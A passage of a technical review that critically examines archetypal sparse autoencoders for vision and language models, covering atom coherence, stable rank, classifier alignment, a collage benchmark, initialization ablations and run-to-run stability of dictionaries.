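It also doesn't seem to predict whether atoms are interpretable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three types of free SAE on three vision models and three image collections, for 27 combinations. To score an atom's interpretability, they had a language model read captions of image patches, describe what made the atom fire, and use that description to predict the atom's activity on other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and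 actual activity. In a survey with 16 participants and two atoms, the language model's scores for individual images correlated with people's scores at 0.62, with a wide confidence interval (0.13 to 0.87).

Across the 27 combinations, neither the OOD score nor coherence (a measure of overlap between atoms, discussed below) had an absolute correlation above 0.6 with the interpretability score. For ViT activations on bird photographs, for example, a TopK SAE had a slightly better OOD score than an SAE with a matching-pursuit encoder (0.72 against 0.76) but a much worse interpretability score (0.02 against 0.28).

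This evidence is limited because Chiaburu and colleagues didn't test an archetypal SAE, and some of their dictionaries may have barely changed during training. The coherence of their vanilla SAEs on DINOv2 is 0.3146 for all three image collections, which suggests the atoms stayed close to the same random initialization.

### Near-parallel atoms

*Coherence* is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in a dictionary. The RA-SAE's coherence is 0.973, so its two most similar atoms are only 13° apart, compared with 43° for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues regard high coherence as a sign of redundancy, so this result counts against the RA-SAE. But coherence depends on a single pair out of about two million, so it can't show whether near-duplicates are common.

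*Stable rank* takes every atom into account:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lVert D \rVert_F^2}{\lVert D \rVert_2^2}.$$

The stable rank is the total squared length of the atoms divided by the part of this total that lies along the direction the atoms share most. It is 1 if all the atoms are parallel and $n$ if there are $n$ perpendicular atoms of equal length. The RA-SAE has a stable rank of 5.9, compared with 142 for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues interpret the low value as a sign of structure, such as concepts built out of other concepts.

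A simpler explanation is that the atoms share a common offset. With unit-length atoms, a stable rank of 5.9 means the average squared cosine between an atom and the most shared direction is 1/5.9, or 0.17. A typical atom has a cosine of about 0.41 with that direction, compared with 0.08 for a TopK atom. Activations with a large mean would produce this pattern, because every weighted average of them contains the mean.

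The size of the effect can be estimated from the average cosine between pairs of atoms. If that average is $\rho$, the stable rank of a large dictionary can't be much above $1/\rho$. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average of 0.298 between the centroids of uncentred DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. A dictionary made of such centroids would have a stable rank of at most about 3.4, whether or not its concepts had any structure. An average cosine of 0.17 would be enough to produce the RA-SAE's stable rank of 5.9.

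The *effective rank*, which measures how evenly a dictionary spreads over all its directions, fits this explanation. It is only 17% lower for the RA-SAE than for the TopK SAE (310 against 372), whereas the stable rank is 24 times lower. One or a few dominant directions on top of an otherwise similar spread would produce this difference.

A common offset can explain the low stable rank only if the activations were uncentred, as in the public code. After centring, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of about zero between centroids. If the experiments used standardized data, as described in the paper, the low stable rank must have another cause.

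Fel and colleagues report a *negative interference* in the codes of 0.012 for the RA-SAE and 135.7 for the TopK SAE. This measure increases when atoms that point in partly opposite directions fire together. An offset shared by the atoms would make such opposition rare, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the concepts are better organized. The measure also grows with the size of the coefficients, which makes it hard to compare dictionaries whose atoms have different lengths.

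The paper reports a *connectivity* score of 0.159 for the RA-SAE and 0.002 for the TopK SAE. It describes a high score as evidence that many concepts can be combined. But the formula is one minus the share of atom pairs that ever fire together, so a higher score means that fewer pairs fire together.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues found that the atoms of their 32,000-atom archetypal dictionary overlap more than nearly perpendicular features would, and interpreted this as evidence about how DINOv2 organizes concepts. That interpretation calls for caution, because coherence on the same model ranges from 0.56 to 0.999 in the table, depending on the method. But a common offset can't explain everything about the later dictionary, because it also contains pairs of atoms that point in almost opposite directions. This would be impossible if both atoms in a pair had a large component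 along the same offset.

### Alignment with classifier weights

The *plausibility* benchmark compares atoms with directions that a model is known to use. An image classifier's last layer has one weight vector per class, and the score for a class is the dot product of its weight vector with the activation. Fel and colleagues find the atom most closely aligned with each weight vector and average the alignments over all classes:

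$$\text{plausibility} = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{classes } i}\Big(\max_{\text{atoms } j} \cos(v_i, d_j)\Big).$$

Here $v_i$ is the weight vector of class $i$, and $d_j$ is atom $j$. The table gives results for small and large dictionaries.

| Model | Atoms | TopK SAE | A-SAE | RA-SAE, δ = 0.1 | RA-SAE, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
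| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| ResNet50 | 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ViT | 512 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| ViT | 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The full results cover four values of δ and seven dictionary sizes for each model. Anchored dictionaries beat the TopK SAE in 80 of the 84 settings. The four exceptions are all RA-SAEs on ConvNeXt with 512 or 1,000 atoms and a δ of 0.1 or 1. The TopK SAE's score on ConvNeXt is low but probably not due to chance alone, since random atoms in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.07 with 512 atoms and 0.09 with 32,000. Still, giving the TopK SAE more than 60 times as many atoms didn't improve its score.

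These gains are large and fairly consistent, but they don't all come from keeping atoms inside the hull. With 32,000 atoms, the loosest constraint tested works best for all three models. On ViT, the strict A-SAE improves on the TopK SAE by 0.08, and relaxing the constraint adds another 0.13.

The relaxation also has a surprisingly large effect on ConvNeXt. A typical standardized activation would have length $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$, so δ = 1 could rotate an atom of that length by only about 1.3°. Yet the average alignment rises from 0.40 to 0.56, which corresponds to a change in angle from 66° to 56°. Perhaps the atoms were much shorter than the activations, or the activations weren't standardized. Training with the relaxation may also have produced different weights on the centroids.

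A dictionary can score high without having a separate atom for each class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a dictionary of 512 atoms must use some atoms for more than one class, yet the strict A-SAE of that size scores 0.59 on ResNet50. An atom halfway between two perpendicular weight vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with both, so a dictionary that merged the classes in pairs could score higher than any dictionary in the table.

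The choice of layer may also favour anchored atoms. Fel and colleagues explain in a Kempner Institute blog post that the test uses concepts from the final layer, where a classifier's training pushes activations toward the weight vector of the correct class. Late in training, activations of the same class tend to gather around their mean, and the centred class means tend to line up with the weight vectors, a pattern called *neural collapse*. A k-means centroid that captures a class would then be close to a weight vector before the SAE is trained.

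Suppose a classifier has two classes with mean activations (3, 1) and (1, 3). The weights that best separate them point along (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Subtracting the overall mean, (2, 2), from the class means gives these same vectors, so on centred data an atom at each class mean would have a plausibility of 1. On uncentred data, the same atoms would score only 0.45. The size of any built-in advantage therefore depends on preprocessing as well as how far the classifier has collapsed.

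The published comparison doesn't score the 32,000 centroids themselves, which would be a direct check. If they scored about as well as the trained A-SAE, that would show that clustering finds class directions in the final layer and that training adds little. It also remains to be shown that anchored atoms align better with the model's own directions in middle layers, where there are no class weights to compare them with.

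### Objects in collages

The other new benchmark tests whether a dictionary can separate objects that appear together. Fel and colleagues used the image generator Midjourney to create twelve sets of objects, such as gems, flowers and watches, with 9 to 20 objects in each set. For each set, they made 4,000 collages of four distinct objects and used half for training and half for testing. A vision model turned each collage into a single pooled activation. Each dictionary had as many atoms as the set had objects.

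They then asked how well an atom's coefficient could indicate whether an object was present. For each object, the benchmark tries every atom and a range of thresholds. It predicts "present" when the coefficient is above the threshold and "absent" otherwise, and keeps the best accuracy. These are the averages over the twelve sets:

| Method | DINOv2 | ResNet50 | SigLIP | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
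| k-means | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.768 | 0.770 |
| Convex NMF | 0.765 | 0.758 | 0.764 | 0.763 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.830 | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.842 |
| TopK SAE | 0.814 | 0.815 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| A-SAE | 0.948 | 0.963 | 0.960 | 0.962 |
| RA-SAE | 0.945 | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.959 |

An accuracy of 0.81 may be only slightly better than always answering "absent", because most objects are absent from most collages. If each collage contains four distinct objects drawn evenly from a set of $n$, always answering "absent" is correct with probability $1 - 4/n$, which is 0.56 for 9 objects, 0.75 for 16 and 0.80 for 20.

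The results confirm that no object appeared twice in the same collage. If objects could repeat, always answering "absent" would score $(1 - 1/n)^4$, which is at least 0.62 for sets of this size. No method can score lower than always answering "absent", because the thresholds tried include each atom's highest coefficient, which makes every answer "absent". Convex NMF scored 0.61 on the flower collages with ResNet50, which would be too low if objects could repeat.

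By the same reasoning, the average baseline can't be higher than 0.758, the lowest average in the table, and the scores on individual sets are consistent with about 0.75. The TopK SAE on DINOv2 achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over that baseline, and the A-SAE about four fifths. Convex NMF and k-means hardly improve on always answering "absent".

The A-SAE's advantage is therefore larger than it appears from the raw accuracies. Its worst score across all 48 combinations of model and object set is 0.89, which is above the TopK SAE's best, 0.87. The strict version is slightly better than the relaxed one on every model, so this gain doesn't depend on leaving the hull.

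However, the benchmark evaluates codes, which come from an encoder that is unconstrained in both kinds of SAE. The hull constrains only the atoms, so an A-SAE could detect an object reliably even if the matching atom pointed in the wrong direction. This matters because no object appears alone in a collage. If the objects contributed equally strong, perpendicular vectors to an uncentred activation, then by the formula from the previous section, the cosine between a strictly anchored atom and its object's direction could be at most 0.69 for 9 objects and 0.82 for 20. High accuracy would still be possible, but using the atom to add or remove an object would also change others.

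The task is also easier than the one researchers use large dictionaries for. There are far fewer objects than dimensions, so the network can keep them apart without superposition. The number of concepts is known in advance, which is never the case for a real model.

Convex NMF also confines its atoms to the hull, but it scores close to the baseline, so the hull constraint alone can't explain the A-SAE's gain. A learned encoder and a sparsity limit can't explain it by themselves either, since the TopK SAE has both. The gain may come from combining all three, or from starting the atoms at cluster means. The poor k-means result doesn't rule out the second explanation, because k-means assigns each collage to a single cluster and so can't mark four objects at once. Poor optimization may also have lowered convex NMF's score, as its low $R^2$ on DINOv2 suggests. Separating these explanations would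 require benchmarking a free TopK SAE that starts from the same centroids as the A-SAE, which Fel and colleagues don't report.

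## Ablation experiments on initialization and centring

The collage benchmark has no free TopK SAE that starts from the same centroids as the archetypal SAE. Brzozowski and Chung trained such a model to test stability. Its runs agreed with each other more closely than archetypal runs did, and it reconstructed activations better. They conclude that the stability reported for archetypal SAEs comes from a shared starting dictionary rather than from the convex hull constraint.

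### Starting at distance zero

Two archetypal runs have identical dictionaries before the first training step, because Fel and colleagues start both from the same centroids. The encoders start from different random weights, but this randomness can affect the atoms only through the gradients.

Two free runs start from unrelated atoms. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average cosine distance from an atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run is about 0.87. Training has to close this gap before the runs can agree, whereas two archetypal runs start in agreement and differ later only if training moves their atoms apart.

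Researchers also differ in what they count as separate runs. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose gave each run new starting weights but kept the order of the training batches fixed. Fel and colleagues changed the batch order but used the same initialization for their archetypal dictionaries in every run. Their experiments therefore did not test how the archetypal SAE responds to different initializations, which Brzozowski and Chung consider the primary source of instability.

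Their distinction between stability and stabilization addresses this problem. Suppose one pair of runs starts 0.88 apart and ends 0.35 apart, while another starts 0 apart and ends 0.17 apart. The second pair is more stable, but its runs have moved apart, so only the first pair shows stabilization. If runs with unrelated starts converge, something in the data or the training objective must be drawing them together.

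### Convergence from random starts

To test for stabilization, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of 4,096-atom SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160m with 50 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Training took about 24,400 steps. Every 100 steps, they used the nearest-neighbour version of the measure to compute the distance between the two dictionaries in each pair. They centred the activations before running k-means.

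The free runs started far apart and moved steadily closer, ending about 0.17 apart. The archetypal runs, which shared their centroids but had random starting values for $W$ and $\Lambda$, started 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart. They also stabilized, but ended about twice as far apart as the free runs. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that the hull slows stabilization in this setting.

The random initialization may partly explain this result. If the random weights in $W$ are spread over many of the 4,096 centroids, each atom starts as an average of much of the data. On centred data that average is close to zero, so the atoms start with small norms, and training must concentrate their weights before they can represent anything specific. One could test this by starting each atom at a centroid chosen at random from a much larger pool, so that two runs begin with different but sensible dictionaries.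 Without such a test, the result applies to this way of initializing an archetypal SAE and not necessarily to the hull constraint in general.

Centring also changes what the experiment tests, because atoms in the hull of the centred centroids can normally point in any direction. The slower convergence must therefore come from the limit on the atoms' length or from the way training moves them, not from keeping them out of regions without data.

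Longer training might change the result too. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that free TopK dictionaries keep converging long after their reconstruction error has settled. In a small transformer that does arithmetic modulo 113, the error levelled off by epoch 20, but the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. The same pattern appeared in three Pythia models, including Pythia-160m. The distances of 0.17 and 0.35 may therefore come from runs that were still converging, so they don't show where either method would end up.

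### Starting a free SAE from the centroids

An *ablation* removes one part of a method to see what that part contributes. Brzozowski and Chung ran theirs in a demonstration notebook published by Fel and colleagues. The notebook uses DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits. They repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia-160m with Wikipedia text. They centred both sets of activations, trained for 20 epochs and measured the final distance between two runs under strict one-to-one matching.

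| Dictionary | Start | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Free | centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The first two rows repeat the original kind of comparison, and the archetypal SAE is again more stable. In the third row, a free SAE that also starts from the centroids is even more stable. Relative to that model, the constraint more than triples the distance between runs on DINOv2 and increases it by about half on Pythia. It also lowers $R^2$ by 0.028 on DINOv2 and 0.156 on Pythia.

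The paper presents the last row as the result of two ablations. One turns off the constraint in an archetypal SAE, which freezes $W$, removes the limit on $\Lambda$ and makes $\Lambda$ the whole dictionary, initialized at the centroids. The other initializes the atoms of an ordinary TopK SAE at the centroids. Both train a free dictionary from the same starting point, with the same encoder and the same loss. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the two must therefore produce identical numbers given the same seeds, so the match is a useful check on the code but not a second piece of evidence.

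They explain the low distances by arguing that k-means puts atoms in dense regions of the data, so each atom has less distance to move and the order of the batches matters less. To test this, they would need to measure how far each dictionary moved from the centroids. If the atoms hardly moved, two runs would agree even if the data did not draw them together. By Brzozowski and Chung's own standard, a distance of 0.068 after a shared start isn't evidence of stabilization either. It does show that archetypal SAEs don't need the constraint to reach their level of agreement.

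A full test would combine both kinds of dictionary with both kinds of initialization, but the table lacks a randomly initialized archetypal SAE. The trajectory experiment includes one, but only for Pythia and with a different distance measure. The evidence that the hull slows stabilization therefore comes from only one layer of one language model.

The ablations also cover only one class of images, one language-model layer and the default settings of the published code, with no search over dictionary sizes, sparsity levels or values of $\delta$. The paper reports no spread across repeated pairs, so it is hard to tell whether the difference between 0.200 and 0.170 on Pythia is meaningful. The drop from 0.433 to 0.068 on DINOv2 is much less likely to be noise.

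The DINOv2 models also reconstruct poorly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.57. Scores in the original benchmark were far higher, and there the relaxed archetypal SAE nearly matched the TopK SAE. The loss in reconstruction that Brzozowski and Chung found may therefore depend on the setting.

They attribute this loss to the smaller set of dictionaries that the constraint allows. But these data were centred, so an archetypal SAE should be able to represent a dictionary as good as the free one. The gap of 0.156 on Pythia suggests that training failed to find such a dictionary, perhaps because learning through $W$ is harder or because 20 epochs were too few.

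### The archetypal runs that never separate

One result in the paper conflicts with the table. In the trajectory experiment, Brzozowski and Chung also trained archetypal SAEs that started from the centroids, and the distance between these runs stayed at zero, but the table lists a final distance of 0.170 for archetypal runs with the same kind of start on the same layer.

The experiments differ in their text, length and distance measure. The nearest-neighbour distance is zero only if every atom in one run has the same direction as some atom in the other. For it to be zero while the strict distance is 0.170, many atoms would have to share the same match, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

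The paper's explanation is that $\delta$ limits how far atoms can drift from the centroids, so two runs can't be more than $2\delta$ apart. This leaves out $W$, which also changes during training. Even with $\delta = 0$, an atom in the earlier example with centroids at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (6, 6) can move from (4, 1) to (1, 4), a cosine distance of 0.53, if its weights change from (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). With $\delta = 1$, the supposed bound is 2, which is the largest cosine distance possible.

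A simpler explanation is that the two runs were the same computation. Many TopK SAEs, including those of Gao and colleagues, start with an encoder copied from the atoms. If these SAEs did too, and both runs saw the batches in the same order, the runs would be identical and the distance would stay at zero. This is a guess, because the paper's list of settings for this experiment doesn't mention the encoder's starting weights or the batch order.

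The flat line is no evidence that archetypal training keeps dictionaries from diverging. The table is better evidence, and in it the archetypal runs diverge more than the free runs that start from the same centroids.

### How a shared mean inflates similarity

Brzozowski and Chung also criticize the stability score itself. Cosine similarity compares directions from the origin, so atoms that all contain the same large mean vector point in roughly the same direction, however else they differ. Brzozowski and Chung compare such atoms to the stars of a distant galaxy, which all appear in almost the same place in the sky even though they are far apart.

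For example, suppose k-means finds four clusters of equal size, with centroids at (4, 3), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (3, 2). The mean is (3, 3). One run ends with the first two centroids as its atoms, and another ends with the last two. The best pairing matches (4, 3) with (3, 2) and (2, 3) with (3, 4). Both pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.998, so the runs appear to agree almost perfectly.

Subtracting the mean turns the first run's atoms into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second run's into (0, 1) and (0, −1). Every atom in one run is perpendicular to every atom in the other, so the stability score is 0. The two dictionaries capture completely different variation in the data, and the earlier score of 0.998 came from the mean.

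The effect is weaker in real models. Centring reduced the average similarity between pairs of centroids from 0.362 to 0.002 for Pythia and from 0.298 to −0.001 for DINOv2. Brzozowski and Chung take the values near zero as consistent with centroids spread evenly in all directions. But centring makes the size-weighted centroids sum to zero, which almost guarantees an average similarity near zero when there are thousands of them. Centroids split equally between (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would also have an average similarity near zero, even though they all lie on one line.

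The paper suggests that the mean makes any two centroids look 0.30 to 0.36 more similar. That is right for unrelated atoms, but too high for atoms that already match well. Suppose all atoms have length 1 and a fraction $\rho$ of each atom's squared length lies along the shared mean. If two atoms have similarity $s$ once the mean is removed, their similarity with the mean included is

$$\rho + (1-\rho)\,s.$$

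With $\rho = 0.298$, two unrelated atoms score 0.298 instead of 0, but two atoms with a true similarity of 0.90 score 0.93.

This formula roughly estimates how much the problem affects the original results. The relaxed archetypal SAE had a stability of 0.927 on DINOv2. If its atoms shared as much of the mean as the rabbit centroids do, centring would reduce this to about 0.90, still far above the TopK SAE's 0.542. The cosine problem therefore probably explains little of that gap. Brzozowski and Chung note that their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, and they removed it from their ablations by centring the data.

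Another way to check a stability score is to compare when atoms fire rather than which direction they point in. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) did this for several types of dictionary trained on CLIP, a model that links images and text. It paired atoms from different runs once by direction and once by how strongly they responded to 50,000 ImageNet images. For a ReLU SAE, which sets negative scores to zero, the average cosine similarity was 0.525 when atoms were paired by direction and 0.496 when they were paired by response. The ranking of the methods was the same in both cases. For archetypal SAEs, firing patterns would show whether two atoms that look alike because of a shared mean also respond to the same images.

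### The paper's preprocessing and its code

Whether the cosine problem affects the original scores depends on how Fel and colleagues prepared their data. Their paper describes standardizing the data, which would remove the problem. But Brzozowski and Chung found no centring or standardization, before k-means or during training, in the demonstration notebook or in the accompanying software library, Overcomplete. The usage example in the Kempner Institute's documentation has no centring step either.

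The mismatch matters for anyone who uses the code, but it doesn't show how the published experiments were run. The notebook's stability numbers clearly lack the preprocessing described in the paper. But the main experiments used hundreds of millions of activations, which Fel and colleagues could have standardized separately before passing them to the library. Brzozowski and Chung write in their main text that the reported scores lack the correction, but in their appendix they claim this only about the notebook.

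They also object to standardization itself, at least for language models. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives special status to the coordinates in which the model stores its activations. Those coordinates are arbitrary in the *residual stream*, the running sum that each layer of a language model reads from and adds to. The objection doesn't apply to the hull of a fixed set of points, because rescaling coordinates leaves every weighted average with the same weights. But it applies to the rest of the method, because rescaling changes which centroids k-means finds, how much each coordinate counts in the reconstruction error and how much room $\delta$ gives an atom.

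### Whether the start is part of the method

Defenders of archetypal SAEs can reply that the shared start is part of the method, not a flaw in the experiment. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)* recommends cluster centres "for stable archetypes". A researcher who follows this advice twice on the same data will get similar dictionaries, which is useful if, for example, two teams want to compare labels for the same atoms. On this view, giving the archetypal SAE a random start does not test the method as proposed.

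This defends the method's repeatability but not its designers' explanation for it. In their blog post, Fel and colleagues attribute the stability to the geometric restriction, because an atom in the hull can't drift arbitrarily. The ablation shows that a free SAE with the same initialization can agree more closely between runs and reconstruct better. If repeatability were the only aim, a researcher could get the same dictionary each time from any method by fixing every seed and the batch order.

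The initialization is also only as repeatable as the k-means clustering that produces it. k-means returns the same centroids when the data and its seed stay the same, but a different seed can produce different clusters. A more demanding test would recompute the centroids for every run, with a new seed or new data. Fel and colleagues mention runs in which they changed 5% or 10% of the data and saw "a similar trend", but they give no numbers and don't say whether they recomputed the centroids. If they did, the results would be some of the best evidence available for the method, but if they reused the centroids, the archetypal runs still shared an initialization.

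As of early December 2026, Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the ablations. Brzozowski and Chung make no claim about the method's other possible benefits, and they didn't rerun the collage or classifier benchmarks.

For an auditor, the most relevant case is a model that has changed. If only the SAE needs retraining, the auditor can reuse the old centroids or keep the old dictionary. But training the model further changes its activations, so the old centroids may no longer describe them. New centroids would give the new dictionary a different initialization, and agreement between archetypal runs with the same initialization doesn't show how many of the old atoms would reappear.

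## Repeated training runs of unconstrained dictionaries

Unconstrained dictionaries change from one training run to the next, but published estimates of how much vary widely. The share of atoms that reappeared under a new seed was 30% in one SAE and 93% in another. Much of this spread comes from differences in dictionary size, the number of active atoms, training length and the rule for counting a match.

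### Two verdicts on TopK

Paulo and Belrose got the 30% figure from an SAE with 131,000 atoms, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42% for an SAE with 32,768 atoms, trained on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160m. They used a strict matching rule that pairs the atoms of two dictionaries twice, once by the atoms themselves and once by the encoder vectors that score them. An atom counts as shared only if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Adding runs increased the share of atoms with a match only slowly, and with nine seeds, about 35% of a run's atoms still appeared in no other run.

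In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic, reporting a stability of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. They attribute the 30% figure to "standard" SAEs, which use a ReLU and a penalty on large coefficients. But Paulo and Belrose mainly trained TopK SAEs, and they found ReLU SAEs more stable, even at the same sparsity.

Song and colleagues also use a different measure from the other team, reporting the average similarity over paired atoms rather than the share of atoms above a threshold. If 42% of atoms had a similarity of 0.95 with their partners and the rest had 0.69, the average would be 0.80, but only 42% would count as shared. Thresholds can also exaggerate small changes. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known features. Across three seeds, 55% of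 the features switched between "recovered" and "not recovered", while the average similarity changed by at most 0.0054.

Song and colleagues' case for TopK comes largely from artificial data, with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three active at a time. The TopK SAE's atoms had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for the standard SAE. They explain this with a uniqueness theorem similar to Garfinkle and Hillar's, which requires exact sparsity, perfect reconstruction and very varied data. The TopK SAE in this test had the right number of atoms and the right K. On real activations nobody knows either number, and reconstruction is never perfect, so we can't use the theorem to predict which kind of SAE will be more stable there.

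### Size, sparsity and training time

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained TopK SAEs of three sizes on text embeddings from a Gemini model. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

| Atoms | K | Atoms matched | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

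The share falls as the dictionary grows, though the larger K may account for part of the last drop. The number of matched atoms still rises, so a larger dictionary contains more atoms that recur and more that don't. Peng and colleagues explain this with a theorem about data built from a fixed set of true features. Under their assumptions, a dictionary too small to hold every feature recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary recovers more of the rare ones. Paulo and Belrose's results fit this account, because the atoms that fired least often were the ones that no other run shared.

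The 93% figure comes from an SAE with only 15 atoms. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) trained it five times on a reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. With so few atoms, the SAE works more like a clustering method than a tool for undoing superposition, so its stability is weak evidence that large dictionaries are stable.

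Agreement also falls when more atoms are active at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of atoms were stable with K = 64, 56% with K = 128 and almost none with K = 256, after a billion training tokens.

Training on more data helps, but reconstruction is a poor guide to when to stop. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but on the language model Gemma-2-2B only 2% of the atoms matched those in the reference SAE, compared with 29% at 50 million tokens.

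These results show that free dictionaries can be much more stable than the baseline in the original archetypal benchmark. That baseline, a TopK SAE trained on DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms and about 200 active at a time, scored only 0.54 for stability. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2, with 4,096 atoms and 40 active, and got 0.84 on the same kind of score. The training recipes differed too, so the number of active atoms may not be the only cause. The RA-SAE's score of 0.93 was also helped by a shared start.

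### Which atoms recur

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms and K = 64, changing only the starting weights. For each atom in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained an atom with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. The mean reappearance rate was about 75%, but few atoms were near the mean. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. The researchers call the first group stable and the second unstable.

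To find out whether stable or unstable atoms matter more, they deleted random atoms from the codes and measured the damage to reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable atoms fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44%), so they deleted four unstable atoms for every stable one. Deleting the stable atoms still did far more damage. But this result is an average over many tokens, so an unstable atom could still matter on the few inputs where it fires, and those may be the inputs an auditor is looking for.

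Unstable atoms also tend to respond to spelling patterns, such as words that start with "Tor", while stable ones more often respond to phrases, grammatical roles and topics. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatically written explanations for unstable atoms and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 classified atoms as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

An auditor with only one dictionary can still estimate which atoms would recur in other training runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests a predictor that uses six statistics from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable atom, the predictor ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone.

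### Different atoms, same subspace

Unstable atoms seldom reappear individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the subspace they span reappears across runs. The leading directions among the unstable atoms of one run also describe the unstable atoms of other runs well. The subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable atoms, so two random subspaces of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. The agreement between leading directions is therefore better evidence that the subspace reappears than the overall overlap is.

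Different training runs can find the same subspace but learn different atoms. Suppose that part of each activation is a point in a plane, and that these points surround the origin evenly. One run learns three atoms of length 1, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. Another learns the same triangle turned by 60°, with atoms at 60°, 180° and 300°. Every point lies between two neighbouring atoms of each run, so both runs can rebuild every point exactly with two active atoms. For example, the point (0, 1) is about 0.58 times the atom at 0° plus 1.15 times the atom at 120° in the first run, and 1.15 times the atom at 60° plus 0.58 times the atom at 180° in the second. No atom in one run has a similarity above 0.5 with any atom in the other, so no atom counts as recurring at the usual threshold. But both runs found the same plane, and their triangles fit the data equally well.

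Anchoring wouldn't determine which triangle the SAE learns. If the points fill a disc of radius 1, their convex hull contains all six atoms, so a strict A-SAE could learn either triangle or any rotation of it.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this shows the mechanism is sufficient to produce the effect, not that it explains every unstable atom in GPT-2.

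Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), three of whom helped design the archetypal SAE, extend this reasoning to concepts that vary continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* shows that Llama 3.1 8B represents the days of the week in a ring and colours on a curved surface. An SAE can capture such a shape with a few atoms that together span the space around it, or with many atoms that each cover a small stretch. The spanning atoms can rotate and the stretches can shift without any loss, so several sets of atoms are equally valid. On this account, researchers should expect unstable atoms and look for groups that fit together instead of interpreting each atom alone.

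Peng and colleagues argue that there is a single correct set of atoms. They prove that if activations are sparse sums of true features, and the data include a rich enough variety of feature combinations, no other equally efficient dictionary describes the activations exactly. Curved shapes can then arise simply because certain features tend to be active together.

If Peng and colleagues are right, larger dictionaries with a suitable K should recover more of the true atoms, and the rising number of matches in their table fits that prediction. If Bhalla and colleagues are right, some disagreement should remain however long an SAE trains. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable atoms levelled off at about 8%. This plateau fits Bhalla and colleagues' account better, although a dictionary of the wrong size could also cause it.

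### When atoms agree but codes don't

An auditor who scans transcripts for suspicious atoms relies on the codes, which record the atoms that activate on each input. Two training runs can learn the same atoms and still activate different ones on the same input. Nelson and colleagues prove that this is possible even when the dictionary is fixed.

A two-dimensional example of their construction is a dictionary with atoms at (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms, and also 0.75 times the sum of the last two. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, so we can't use reconstruction error to choose between them.

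The theorem establishes only that such a dictionary exists, and the one in the proof is extreme because all its atoms lie in a subspace with only K dimensions. The proof also uses negative coefficients, which TopK SAEs don't normally use. For example, to rebuild (1, 0) from the third and fourth atoms, the fourth must have a coefficient of −0.75. The theorem shows that stable atoms don't guarantee stable codes, but experiments are needed to show how unstable the codes of trained SAEs are.

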